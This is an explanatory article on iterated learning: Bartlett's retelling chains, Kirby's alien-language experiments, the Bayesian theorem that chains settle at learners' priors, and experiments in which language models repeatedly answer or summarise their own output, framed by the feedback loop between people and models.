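# Iterated learning between people and language models: what happens when each trains on the other

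## What is the loop between people and language models?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a very large collection of text, much of it written by people. People now ask these models questions and adopt some of the answers, which changes what they believe or write. Developers then train later models on some of this new writing, which completes the human–model loop.

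Cognitive scientists had a theory of roughly similar processes before language models existed. They studied iterated learning, in which each person learns something from the behaviour of someone who learned it the same way, and found that what is passed along changes in fairly regular directions. How far their findings apply to the loop between people and language models depends on how closely it resembles the chains of learners they studied.

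### One fact, one turn

In an invented example, a retired lock-keeper writes on a local history site that the footbridge in her town dates from 1811. She has seen the builder's bill, but the plaque on the bridge gives 1821, and a few dozen other web pages repeat that date.

A developer collects text from the web, including her page, and pretrains a model on it. Pretraining adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. Her page pushes the weights slightly towards 1811, and the other pages push them towards 1821, but the model does not keep the pages as separate documents. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on sample answers and on people's judgements of its answers, so that it behaves like an assistant. In-context learning happens during use and does not change the weights. The model picks up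 a fact or a pattern from the text it is given, so a user who pastes in the lock-keeper's page can get the answer 1811 even if training favoured 1821.

Now a schoolteacher writing a walking guide asks the model for the date of the bridge, gets 1821, and publishes the guide online with that date. When the developer next gathers text, the new collection includes the guide, which looks like any other human source. Nothing in it shows that the date came from a model, or that the model learned it from pages the developer had already collected.

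*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the same cycle for opinions and values. Models learn these from human data in pretraining and post-training, influence users in conversation, and are then trained on the opinions they have influenced. Qiu and colleagues argue that developers treat people's judgements of answers in post-training as an independent source of truth, although earlier models may already have shaped those judgements. In the walking guide example, a rater who has read the guide would mark 1821 as correct.

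Loops like this are older than chatbots. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes one in recommender systems, the programs that suggest videos, products or routes. Users' choices supply the training data, and the trained system then influences their next choices. The paper acknowledges that librarians and television advertisements always influenced people too, but argues that AI has made the influence more pervasive, persuasive, traceable, rapid and complex. It also identifies a gap in the evidence that matters for language models as well. To observe a full turn of the loop, a researcher would need records of what the system suggested, how people reacted and how the developer retrained the system on those reactions, and existing studies lack these.

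Model output can also reach a training set without a person repeating it first, because developers deliberately add synthetic data, which is training text produced by a model. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lists synthetic data among the training material for Claude Fable 5, along with public internet text and other datasets. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a text corpus of more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that includes synthetic text. A developer knows where its own synthetic text came from, whereas the date in the walking guide has no label showing its origin.

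### Bartlett's chains

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett used a chain of this sort in laboratory experiments at Cambridge. He ran his early experiments on remembering in the 1910s, and his 1932 book *Remembering* made them famous. According to Wagoner (2015), in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*, Bartlett got the idea for the chain on a walk with the mathematician Norbert Wiener. A participant read a passage twice at normal speed, waited 15 to 30 minutes and wrote it down from memory. The next participant read that version instead of the original and did the same, and so on, as in the game of telephone. Bartlett called this method serial reproduction. In *Experiments on Remembering* (1995), a chapter of the reissued book, he says he used it because a rumour or a story gets its final form from "many different successive social reactions", which an experiment on one person at a time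 cannot reproduce.

His best-known material was "War of the Ghosts", a Native American story translated by the anthropologist Franz Boas. Near the end, a young man comes home from a battle among ghosts and falls down at sunrise, and "something black came out of his mouth". In one chain of retellings, a black thing rushed from his mouth in the first version and flew out in the third. In the fourth it became his soul, which still "fled black". By the sixth his spirit simply fled, a stock phrase for dying, and in the ninth a companion told him that he would not die, "but he did". Pictures changed in a similar way. In one series of drawings, an Egyptian hieroglyph of an owl became a black cat after the third participant reversed and doubled the curve of the wing, which left later participants copying something that looked like a tail.

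Wagoner reports that, across many kinds of text, proper names dropped out and numbers rarely lasted more than a few retellings. Arguments shrank to a bare statement of conventional opinion, and some conclusions turned into their opposites.

Bartlett offered selected examples and hardly any statistics, and the memory researcher Roediger later complained that the book contains "not one true experiment". Wagoner defends the approach as a close study of single cases, which was normal for its time. That is a fair historical defense, but it doesn't establish how often an owl becomes a cat. A modern experiment, *Bartlett revisited*, provides some of the missing measurements. It used lists of related words, which tend to make people "remember" an associated word that was never on the list. The number of correct words stayed constant when one person recalled a list repeatedly, but fell markedly when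 the list passed from person to person. The number of words that had never been on the list held steady in both conditions, so they made up a growing share of what people recalled along the chain.

### Kirby's languages

Bartlett used chains to study memory and convention. In the late 1990s the linguist Simon Kirby and several others began using them to explain why human languages have the structure they do. Every child learns a language from people who once learned it as children. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) credits Kirby with the iterated learning model of 2001, which simplifies this process. A learner sees some utterances, forms a hypothesis about the language they come from and uses it to produce new utterances, which are all that the next learner sees.

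The early simulations started from languages with a random signal for every meaning. Over the generations the languages became compositional, meaning that parts of a signal came to stand for parts of a meaning, as "cyan" and "pentagon" do in "cyan pentagon". Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, attributes this to each learner hearing only a limited sample of the language. An arbitrary word disappears as soon as one generation happens not to hear it, but a regular pattern survives because learners can infer the missing cases from the ones they heard.

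*Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory* (Kirby, Cornish and Smith, 2008) tried this on people. Participants learned an "alien" language of written labels for 27 pictures, which combined three shapes, three colours and three kinds of movement. Each participant trained on about half of the pictures and then labelled all 27. Those answers became the language for the next participant. None of them guessed that they were learning from another participant's answers. Each of the four chains had ten people and started from 27 random words.

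By the tenth generation the four languages had between two and five words left. In one of them, *tuge* stood for anything that moved horizontally and *poi* for anything that spiralled, whatever its colour or shape. Such a language is easy to learn, and towards the end of some chains people reproduced every label exactly, including those for pictures they had never seen in training. But it is nearly useless for telling a blue triangle from a red one. In a second experiment, Kirby and colleagues removed ambiguous words from the training set before each new participant saw it. The final languages kept between 12 and 23 words, and in one chain the labels developed separate parts for colour, shape and motion. The two experiments used the same sort of learners and differed only in this filter, which changed the kind of language the chains produced.

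### Priors, posteriors and where a chain settles

To predict where a chain will go, theorists describe the learner using Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in light of data. *Model 16*, a tutorial on modelling cultural evolution, explains the rule with an example in which you wake up with a headache and can think of three causes. The prior is how probable you considered each cause before the headache. The likelihood is how probable a headache would be if that cause were at work. The posterior is how probable you should consider each cause now. It equals the prior times the likelihood, divided by the sum of those products for all three causes so that the posteriors add up to one.

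| Cause | Prior | Likelihood of a headache | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dehydration | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.735 |
| Brain tumour | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.163 |
| Indigestion | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.102 |

Dehydration and a tumour are about equally likely to cause a headache (0.9 against 0.8), so the difference between their posteriors comes almost entirely from their priors. Indigestion had the highest prior of the three but has the lowest posterior, because it seldom causes headaches.

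Griffiths and Kalish suggest treating a prior as the amount of evidence a learner would need before adopting a hypothesis. A prior need not be innate or a conscious opinion. It can include knowledge from other fields, the limits of working memory and the biases of a learning method. For a language model, what belongs to the prior depends on what counts as the data. When a user pastes a page into a question, the page is the data, and the prior includes everything the model learned in pretraining and post-training. During pretraining, the collected text is the data, and the prior comes from the design of the model and its training procedure.

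In iterated learning, the data come from another person. If the headache case is passed on by word of mouth, each teller decides on a cause and mentions a symptom or two that fit it, and the listener infers a cause from those. The bottleneck is the limited amount of data that passes from one learner to the next, here a symptom or two. An experiment by Tamariz and Kirby, which Kirby describes, shows its effect. People copied an abstract drawing down a chain, and the copies stayed as complex as the original when participants could see the previous drawing, but grew steadily simpler when they had to draw from memory.

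The last term is the stationary distribution, the long-run pattern into which a chain settles wherever it started. In an example with only two causes and made-up rates, one listener in ten switches from the teller's dehydration to indigestion, and two in ten switch the other way. If the first teller believed in dehydration, the tenth listener does so with a probability of 68%. If the first teller believed in indigestion, that probability is 65%. Both probabilities are approaching two thirds, which is the rate of switching to dehydration divided by the sum of the two rates, 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1). Beliefs still change from one teller to the next after the chain settles, but the probability of each belief stays the same. If nobody ever switched, the chain would keep its first belief. The switching rates come from the priors, the likelihoods and the bottleneck, and Griffiths and Kalish proved that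 for one kind of ideal learner the stationary distribution is the prior itself.

### Where the loop departs from a laboratory chain

The human–model loop differs from these chains in four respects, and each of them changes the prediction.

The loop has two kinds of learner, people and models, which take turns. The proofs of Griffiths and Kalish assume that every learner in the chain has the same prior and learns in the same way. But the schoolteacher, who has walked over the bridge, has different expectations about its date than a program that has only processed data about it. Developers also change the models from one generation to the next.

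Each of Bartlett's participants wrote for one successor, whereas a single language model's output reaches millions of people at once. Qiu and colleagues represent this mathematically as one language model connected to many users. The model pools what all the users believe and sends the result back to them. The users never talk to one another, which is a considerable simplification.

Old data also remain available. In the alien-language experiment, participants from the second onward had no access to the original 27 words, but a developer gathering text for a new model can still include the lock-keeper's page, along with books printed long before any language model existed. Pedreschi and colleagues stress that online systems also leave a lasting record of what they suggested and what people then chose.

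People also keep getting new evidence from the world. Kirby's participants had nothing to check their labels against, because an alien language has no correct answer outside the chain, but an estimate of a bridge's cost can be checked against the builder's bill. In the model of Qiu and colleagues, every user keeps taking noisy measurements of the truth while also learning from the language model. Qiu and colleagues add that people's attempts at fact-checking, and abilities that language models acquire from sources other than humans, work against the loop. Their equations include neither force, and they leave how these forces interact with the loop as an open problem.

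## Why does a chain of learners drift towards what its members already expected?

Each learner in a chain combines the previous learner's data with a prior. Every learner applies the prior again, but only the first sees the original data, so the prior gradually outweighs that data. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, for one kind of ideal learner, a chain settles at the prior whatever the first learner saw.

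### The theorem and its proof

The theorem applies to a chain in which each learner sees only what the previous learner produced. All the learners share the same prior and use the correct likelihood, meaning they know how probable any piece of data would be coming from someone who held a given hypothesis. They choose a hypothesis by sampling from the posterior. If the posterior gives dehydration 70% and indigestion 30%, a learner chooses dehydration seven times out of ten and indigestion the other three, rather than always picking the likelier cause. Griffiths and Kalish defend this assumption by pointing to many experiments in which people's choices follow the probabilities in this way, which psychologists call probability matching.

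For the proof, write p(h) for the prior probability of a hypothesis h, p(d | h) for the probability that a learner who holds h produces the data d, and p(h′ | d) for the posterior probability of a hypothesis h′ after seeing d. Suppose the current learner holds each hypothesis with its prior probability. To find the probability that the next learner adopts h′, add up every route to it, over all hypotheses h and all possible data d:

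Σ_d Σ_h p(h′ | d) p(d | h) p(h) = Σ_d p(h′ | d) p(d)

= Σ_d p(d | h′) p(h′) = p(h′)

In the first line, adding up p(d | h) p(h) over all hypotheses gives p(d), the overall probability of the data. The second line uses Bayes' rule to replace p(h′ | d) p(d) with p(d | h′) p(h′). The probabilities of all the data that h′ could produce add up to one, which leaves p(h′). So if one learner's beliefs follow the prior, the next learner's do too, which makes the prior a stationary distribution.

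The step with Bayes' rule needs all three assumptions about the learners. Because learners sample from the posterior, the posterior probability of h′ is also the probability that a learner adopts it. Because they share a prior and use the correct likelihood, the probabilities in a learner's calculation match those of the process that generates the data.

The chain can reach the prior from any starting point only if it can also move from every hypothesis to every other, in one or more steps. It cannot do this if the data always reveal the previous learner's hypothesis with certainty, because each learner then adopts that same hypothesis.

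Griffiths and Kalish noticed that a chain of learners is a form of Gibbs sampling. Statisticians use this method when a probability distribution over two unknowns is too complicated to calculate. They draw a value for one unknown given the other, then for the other given the first, and repeat. After enough rounds, the values follow that distribution. A chain of learners alternates between hypotheses and data in the same way, so results about Gibbs sampling also apply to it, including that the distance from the prior shrinks geometrically with each generation.

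The size of the bottleneck does not affect the result. A tighter bottleneck changes p(d | h), but the probabilities of all possible data still add up to one, whether d is a single word or a thousand pages. The bottleneck does affect how often learners switch hypotheses, and so how quickly the influence of the starting point fades. Griffiths and Kalish (2005), in *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*, simulated this with 260 possible languages, giving half of the prior probability to the four compositional ones. Whether each learner heard one, three or ten examples, each language's long-run frequency was close to its prior probability. But with ten examples a single language could dominate for hundreds of generations, so a chain with a wide bottleneck can look stable long before it reaches the prior.

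### One bridge, two stories

In an invented example, villagers pass on a story about an old footbridge that served either a mill or a canal. Before hearing anything, every villager gives the mill a probability of 0.6 and the canal 0.4. Each teller settles on one account and passes on a single detail, which fits that account with a probability of 0.9 and the other with a probability of 0.1.

A listener who hears a detail that fits the mill gives the mill a posterior of (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), or 0.93. After a detail that fits the canal, the posterior for the mill is 0.14. If listeners sample their beliefs from these posteriors, the probability that a teller who believes in the mill produces a listener who believes in the canal is 0.148, and the probability of the opposite switch is 0.222. In the long run, the share of villagers who believe in the mill is 0.222 / (0.222 + 0.148),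 or 0.6.

If the details fit the teller's account with a probability of only 0.55, the two switching probabilities rise to 0.396 and 0.594. The long-run share is 0.594 / (0.594 + 0.396), which is still 0.6.

Suppose that listeners always adopt the more probable account, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) hypothesis, instead of sampling. When the reliability is 0.9, a listener believes whichever account the detail fits, because a prior of 0.6 is too weak to change the decision. One listener in ten hears a misleading detail and switches, in either direction, so the chain settles at 50%. When the reliability is 0.55, even a detail that fits the canal leaves the mill with a posterior of 0.55, so every listener chooses the mill and the chain settles at 100% after one retelling. The outcome changes at a reliability of 0.6, where a single detail is exactly as strong as the prior.

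| Reliability of the detail | Samplers who believe in the mill after ten retellings, if the first teller did | The same, if the first teller believed in the canal | Long run, samplers | Long run, listeners who choose the likelier account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 86% | 21% | 60% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 60% | 59% | 60% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 100% |

### How a weak bias produces a strong pattern

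The theorem was awkward for researchers such as Kirby, who used the bottleneck to explain the structure of languages. Their simulated learners did not seem to need a strong preference for regularity. Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, call the theorem "startling" for this reason. If learners sample, the bottleneck has no effect on which languages eventually emerge, and languages can be overwhelmingly regular only if the prior overwhelmingly favours regularity.

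They found the explanation in the rule learners use to choose a hypothesis. In the bridge example, suppose half of the details fit both accounts equally well. A listener who hears one of these has only the prior to go on. A sampler then chooses the mill 60% of the time, but a listener who always picks the more likely account chooses it every time. If the other half of the details are still 90% reliable, a formula from Griffiths and Kalish gives the mill a long-run share of 92% among listeners who always pick the more likely account, for any prior between 0.5 and 0.9. Within that range, the result depends only on which account the prior favours, so a village that leans towards the mill by 51 to 49 ends up as lopsided as one that leans by 89 to 11.

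Dowman and colleagues showed the same effect in a model of language. A language in their model assigns each of four meanings to one of four classes, much as English verbs belong to different classes according to how they form the past tense. Of the 256 possible languages, four are completely regular, with all the meanings in one class. The prior slightly favoured regularity. Each completely regular language was 1.7 times as probable as each completely irregular one, and the four regular languages together had 2.3% of the prior probability. Learners who sampled would have kept that share unchanged. When learners instead chose the most likely language, the four regular languages made up 58% of the long-run distribution with ten examples per generation, 70% with six and 84% with three. In this model, a tighter bottleneck does change the long-run distribution, because learners with less evidence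 rely on the prior more often.

When Dowman and colleagues made some meanings more frequent than others, irregular forms survived mostly among the frequent meanings, because learners heard those forms often enough to learn them. Similarly, the ten most common English verbs all have irregular past tenses.

In *Simulating Language 8*, a lecture on a 2007 paper with Dowman and Griffiths, Kirby concludes that, in general, very weak biases can produce strong universal patterns if, and only if, learners pick the best hypothesis. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* points out that a feature shared by nearly every language is therefore not enough to show that people have a strong bias towards it. The final distribution in a chain reveals how strong the learners' prior is if they sample, but may reveal little more than which hypothesis they favoured if they choose the most likely one.

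### Learners who estimate a frequency

The villagers choose between two accounts, but people often have to learn a frequency, such as how often speakers use one word rather than another. Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, model this with a Beta-binomial learner. Suppose a learner hears two names for the same object, and the first name comes up *k* times out of *n*. The learner behaves as if they had already heard each name *a* times, and adds these prior counts to the real ones. The average of the learner's posterior for the first name's frequency is then (*k* + *a*) / (*n* + 2*a*).

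The model is named after two distributions. The binomial distribution gives the probability of hearing the first name k times out of n, given its true frequency. The Beta distribution describes the learner's beliefs about that frequency. The combination is convenient because updating a Beta prior on binomial data always produces another Beta distribution, so the learner only has to add the counts to the prior's parameters.

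*Model 16* illustrates how the size of a determines the shape of the prior. When a is 1, the prior is flat, so the learner considers every frequency equally likely. When a is larger, the prior peaks in the middle, so the learner expects the two names to be about equally common. When a is below 1, the prior is U-shaped, with most of its probability near 0 and 1, so the learner expects one name to be used almost always.

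These priors are hard to tell apart by watching one learner. A learner who hears the first name nine times out of ten has an average estimate of 0.83 if a = 1 and 0.89 if a = 0.1. In both cases, the learner appears to be roughly copying what they heard.

Chains of learners with a = 0.1 and a = 5 behave very differently. With a = 0.1, each learner's average estimate is slightly closer to the middle than the data are, but the chain still reaches the extremes by chance. A learner who has heard each name five times out of ten will often produce the first name three or seven times, and the next learner starts from there. The count changes at random until it reaches 0 or 10, where it tends to stay, because a sampler who has heard the same name ten times out of ten repeats it ten times with a probability of about 93%. With a = 5, the average estimate after ten out of ten is only 0.75, so the chain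 soon returns to the middle.

### Tests on people

The theorem is easier to test on people with a task for which psychologists already know the prior, such as learning how one quantity depends on another. Earlier experiments had shown that people learn this relationship most easily when one quantity rises in a straight line with the other.

In an experiment at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, 288 psychology students saw horizontal bars of different widths and guessed the height of the vertical bar that went with each. After each of 50 training guesses, a third bar showed the right height. Each student then made 50 more guesses without feedback, half of them for new widths. Without the students' knowledge, these guesses became the "right" heights for the next student. The students formed 32 chains of nine. Eight chains started from a rising line, eight from a falling line, eight from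 a U-shaped curve and eight from random pairs of widths and heights.

Twenty-eight of the 32 chains settled on a rising line, usually within a few generations. These included all eight chains that started with a rising line and 20 of the other 24, some of which had started with pure noise. Three chains settled on a falling line and one never settled. This pattern fits a prior that gives most of its probability to rising lines and a little to falling ones, although 32 chains are too few to measure the prior exactly.

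Reali and Griffiths looked for a bias that was hard to see in individuals. They showed 30 Berkeley students six moving objects, ten times each, with two invented names for each object. The names were split 0 to 10 for one object, 1 to 9 for the next, and so on up to 5 to 5. The students then chose a name for each object ten times. When the less common name had come up 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 times in training, they chose it on average 0.3, 0.9, 1.6, 3.6, 4.7 and 5 times. Only six of the 30 stuck to one name for every object. From this experiment alone, one would conclude that people match the frequencies they hear.

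Reali and Griffiths then ran the same task as ten chains of five people. By the fourth generation every object in every chain had a single name, including those that had started with an even split. The prior that best fitted the chains was steeply U-shaped, with a = 0.026. The review *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes a similar result by Smith and Wonnacott, whose chains gradually removed unpredictable variation from a miniature language. Both studies used adults and fairly simple tasks, the conditions under which individuals are most likely to match frequencies.

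Reali and Griffiths replaced the names with coin flips to check whether passing anything along a chain makes it more uniform, whatever people expect. Fifty new participants, again in ten chains of five, watched ten flips and then predicted ten more. The first person in each chain saw a 9-to-1 split. In nine of the ten chains the predictions moved towards an even split, and the best-fitting prior peaked in the middle, with a = 4.38. The same procedure had produced the opposite drift with names, so the procedure alone cannot explain why names were lost.

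In the tenth chain, the first member saw nine tails and one head and predicted ten tails, and everyone after that also predicted lopsided results. Reali and Griffiths suggest that these participants thought the coin was a trick one. A prior with two parts, 95% for a nearly fair coin and 5% for a biased one, fitted the ten chains significantly better than a prior with a single peak.

The experiment with names also bears on whether people sample a hypothesis or choose the most likely one (MAP). The sampling model predicted a participant's next count correctly with a probability equivalent to 0.41, compared with 0.30 for the MAP model. This favours sampling, but only for one simple task, and Reali and Griffiths did not test rules between the two.

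These experiments support the theorem to different degrees. Reali and Griffiths estimated the prior for names from the same chains it was meant to explain, so its good fit shows that the theory can describe the drift but not that it can predict it. The coin experiment is better evidence because most people's expectations about coins are well known. The experiment with bars is the strongest evidence because other researchers had already measured the bias in people who were not part of any chain.

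### Beyond a single chain

Griffiths and Kalish extended their theorem from a chain to a large population in which each newcomer learns from one person picked at random. The share of the population that holds each hypothesis converges to the prior. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, found that this convergence does not occur when a newcomer learns from several people but assumes that they all speak the same language.

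One of Smith's simulations has two languages, with priors of 0.6 and 0.4. Each learner hears three utterances, with a 5% chance of an error in each, and samples a language from the posterior. If all three utterances come from the same speaker, the first language settles at 60% of the population, as the theorem predicts. If each utterance may come from a different speaker, one language takes over almost completely. The first language ends up with about 98% of the population if it starts with more than about 45%. Otherwise the second language takes over.

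The takeover happens because learners treat a majority as stronger evidence than it is. Suppose two utterances fit the first language and one fits the second. One utterance on each side cancels out, and the remaining one is 19 times as probable under the first language as under the second (0.95 against 0.05). Learners therefore treat a two-to-one split among speakers as 19-to-one evidence for the first language, so the majority grows in every generation. The effect is stronger when learners hear more utterances. With a prior of 0.51 and equal starting shares, the first language settles at 55% when they hear two and at 99.7% when they hear five.

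Smith notes that the original result might hold again if learners realised that their teachers could differ, but the simulations did not test this. A developer's training text comes from a very large number of writers, so the human–model loop is closer to the case of many teachers than to a single chain. The proof also does not apply if learners have different priors or keep receiving evidence from the world.

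### Settled chains and true beliefs

Even where the theorem holds, it describes the distribution of beliefs over many chains. Each villager settles on one account or the other, so the theorem does not predict that anyone will end up 60% sure of the mill. If a thousand villages told the story separately for long enough, about 600 would have a current teller who believed in the mill. Within any one village, the mill would be the current account in about 60% of generations. So a single chain that ends with the canal is no evidence against the theorem.

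A chain that drifts towards the prior may also drift towards the truth, since priors can be accurate. The participants who moved from nine tails towards five were right that most coins are fair. But the experimenter had secretly switched to a coin with two heads or two tails for the flips that started their chain, so they were wrong about those flips.

A chain loses information even when its prior is accurate. In the bridge example, suppose 60% of such bridges served mills, and the first villager sees a detail of the bridge that indicates correctly, 90% of the time, whether it served a mill. If that villager samples from the posterior, they are right 82% of the time. Villagers far down the chain believe in the mill 60% of the time whether or not there was one, so they are right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Across many bridges, they believe in mills at the correct rate, but their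 beliefs contain no information about which bridges served mills.

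## What do language models drift towards when they pass information along?

When people pass information along a chain, it drifts towards what they already expect. The same could hold for language models if they have something like a prior and combine it with data roughly as the theorem requires. Researchers have tested this by having models repeatedly answer, summarise or rewrite their own output.

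### Two meanings of a model's prior

In the simplest chains, the model's weights stay fixed, and at each step the model writes a new text from an instruction and the previous text. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the model keeps no memory of earlier steps, so each new text depends only on those two inputs. The previous text is the data, and the prior lies mainly in the weights, which reflect conventional opinions and stereotypes from human writing as well as effects of post-training, such as a habit of politeness. Such a chain can therefore drift towards what people expect or towards what a developer introduced.

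In other chains, a developer retrains the model in each round on the previous round's output. This changes the weights, so the prior can only be what stays the same between rounds: the architecture (the design of the network), the training procedure and any base model from which each round starts. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) held this prior constant in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* by starting each of ten rounds from the same base model instead of the latest one.

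When a fixed model rewrites the lock-keeper's page, its tendency to date the footbridge to 1821 is part of the prior, whereas the pages that give 1821 are part of the data when a developer trains a new model from scratch. The rest of this section deals with fixed models.

### Reading a prior off a chain of answers

If a chain settles at the prior, running one for long enough should reveal the prior. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) applied this idea to GPT-4. In one task, the prompt gives the current age of a random man and asks how long he will live. If GPT-4 answers 78, a program picks a random age between 1 and 78, say 23, and the next prompt asks about a man of 23. The program treats all ages up to 78 as equally likely because one could meet the man at any point in his life. Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of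 12 rounds for each task and took the final answers as a sample from GPT-4's prior.

GPT-4 was tested on tasks for which psychologists had already used chains of people to estimate human priors. For six everyday quantities, including lifespans, film running times and the baking times of cakes, GPT-4's most common answers matched people's, though the full distributions sometimes differed. For example, people overestimate how long pharaohs reigned, apparently because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt, and GPT-4's answers were more accurate.

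A recovered prior should also predict how the model answers new questions. Zhu and Griffiths tested this by having GPT-4 judge how strongly a protein turns a gene on or off. The results give the method only modest support. For proteins that turn a gene on, predictions based on the recovered prior had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's new judgements, but a flat prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely, did almost as well, at 0.85. For proteins that turn a gene off, the correlation was 0.79 with the recovered prior and 0.72 with the flat prior, although the flat prior had a slightly smaller average error.

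Zhu and Griffiths also asked GPT-4 about events for which the human prior is unknown. The median answers were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars. Each prompt in these chains gave a date for an earlier milestone, such as human-level AI. The program picked that date at random between 2024 and the previous answer. Picking at random is reasonable for a stranger's age, because we could meet a stranger at any point in their life, but there is no similar reason to think that human-level AI is equally likely to arrive in any of those years. The medians may therefore depend on how the program picked dates as well as on GPT-4's expectations.

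The results for coins are harder to interpret. GPT-4 saw the number of heads in ten flips and predicted the number in the next 100, and the program used that prediction to simulate ten more flips. The chains drifted towards all heads or all tails. Zhu and Griffiths say this matches human priors, but in some of the human chains they use for comparison, people learned two names for an object. When Reali and Griffiths used coins, most of their human chains drifted towards an even split.

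*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) offers an explanation that doesn't require the model to believe in trick coins. Suppose the model copies the proportion it sees, so that three heads out of ten becomes a prediction of 30 out of 100. On average the next ten flips will again contain three heads, but by chance the number wanders until it reaches 0 or 10. It then stays there, because a model that sees ten heads out of ten predicts 100 out of 100, and one that sees none predicts none. Of many chains that start with three heads, 30% will end with all heads and 70% with all tails. The final answers then form two peaks that look like a prior but reflect only chance and the starting points.

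Cui and Yu tested this on six models by varying the starting point and checking whether the chain ended in the same place. GPT-4o mini behaved like a copier, and the share of its chains that ended in all heads closely followed the starting proportion. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet settled around an even split wherever they started, and Llama 3.1 70B settled at low proportions of heads. GPT-4o always ended at all heads, apparently because it avoided predicting zero heads, so its chains could get stuck only at all heads. For lifespans, each model's chains ended in much the same distribution from any starting age. A model that ignored its prior would instead predict that every man is about to die, because the likelihood alone is highest for the shortest possible lifespan.

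A chain that fails this test has not revealed a prior, but a chain that passes may not have revealed one either. In the story of the mill and the canal, listeners who always chose the more probable account also reached the same long-run pattern from any start, but that pattern was not the prior. GPT-4o's coin chains reached the same result every time, yet Cui and Yu do not conclude that the model has a prior that every coin will land heads.

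### Does a chain reproduce a bias or amplify it?

Zhu and Griffiths's method works only if the model samples its answers from the posterior. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) assumes instead that each model picks the most probable hypothesis, and predicts a different outcome.

Ren and colleagues assume that all the models share a prior. Each model learns from its predecessor's examples, discards hypotheses that fail at some task, and produces new examples from the most probable hypothesis left. They prove that such a chain ends at a peak of the prior among the hypotheses that pass this filter. Their proof compares the chain with expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that improves a hypothesis step by step until it fits the observed data and the prior as well as possible. A long chain has no outside data left to fit, so each step moves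 only towards hypotheses with higher prior probability.

Under Griffiths and Kalish's theorem, a hypothesis with 40% of the prior keeps 40% of the long-run distribution, but under Ren and colleagues' theory it can disappear because another hypothesis has slightly more. They note that the chain then makes fewer mistakes if the favoured hypothesis is correct. It does harm when several hypotheses are good and the chain keeps only one, or when the favoured one is bad. The filter can prevent the chain from settling on a bad hypothesis, much as removing ambiguous words stopped Kirby's alien languages from shrinking to a few labels.

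To apply this to language models, Ren and colleagues assume that in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference. The idea comes from earlier work by Xie and colleagues, who treated a model's response to a set of examples as if the model had inferred a hidden rule behind them. If a model has seen examples *d*, the probability that it produces new examples *d′* is then

p(d′ | d) = Σ_h p(d′ | h) p(h | d)

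This is an average over all rules *h*, weighted by each rule's probability given the examples. Ren and colleagues replace the average with the single most probable rule. This approximation is accurate when the examples clearly favour one rule, but then the next model will usually infer the same rule and the chain will hardly drift. When the examples are ambiguous, the prior matters more, but so do the other rules in the average, which the approximation ignores. A perfectly Bayesian model that drew its answers from the full average would be a sampler, so its chain would settle at the prior without amplifying it.

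Amplification therefore requires the model to favour its first choice more than the posterior does. A low temperature has this effect, because temperature controls how often a model chooses a less probable next word. The design of a chain can also force a choice. Ren and colleagues tested their theory with a puzzle in which objects may or may not switch on a light. The model sees which combinations of objects switched on the light, writes down one rule covering every object, and generates new examples from that rule for the next model. They report that their experiments with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x7B support the theory. But writing down one rule already removes the other possible rules from the chain, which does not happen when a model continues or rewrites a text.

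A model that always picks the most probable hypothesis does not necessarily amplify its bias. In the story of the mill and the canal, listeners who did this ended up evenly divided when the details were 90% reliable, although their prior favoured the mill. This is consistent with Ren and colleagues' proof, because a chain can stop at a lower peak of the prior instead of the highest.

The starting assumption, that language models behave like Bayesian learners, is also uncertain. Zhu and Griffiths call it the key assumption of their method and say that the relation between predicting the next word and Bayesian inference needs more work. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that GPT-3, like the students who guessed the heights of bars, favoured relationships in which one quantity rises with the other. Examples in the prompt could shift this preference.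 A Bayesian learner would behave this way, but other kinds of learner could too.

### Stories and attractors

Researchers can study chains of stories and articles without such a theory, by comparing the texts at each step. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave ChatGPT (the 9 January 2023 version) material from five earlier experiments on people. They asked it to shorten each story, leaving out information if necessary, and then gave it the shortened version with the same request. Each chain had three steps, and they ran five chains for each experiment.

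ChatGPT kept the kinds of information that people tend to keep. Details that fitted gender stereotypes survived about 6 percentage points more often than details that contradicted them. The gap was about 12 points between negative and positive details, and about 32 points between social and non-social ones. Warnings that a product could injure someone had the largest advantage. ChatGPT also mostly retold ambiguous details as negative, such as when the heroine of a story about a flight sees a man "take an old woman's bag", which could mean help or theft.

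These biases were already present in the first summary. In the experiment on stereotypes, by contrast, people at first preserved details that contradicted the stereotype better, and stereotypical details gained an advantage only later in the chain. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that human biases can arise in attention, memory or communication, whereas a model's biases come from its training text. A model could therefore have the same bias as people for different reasons.

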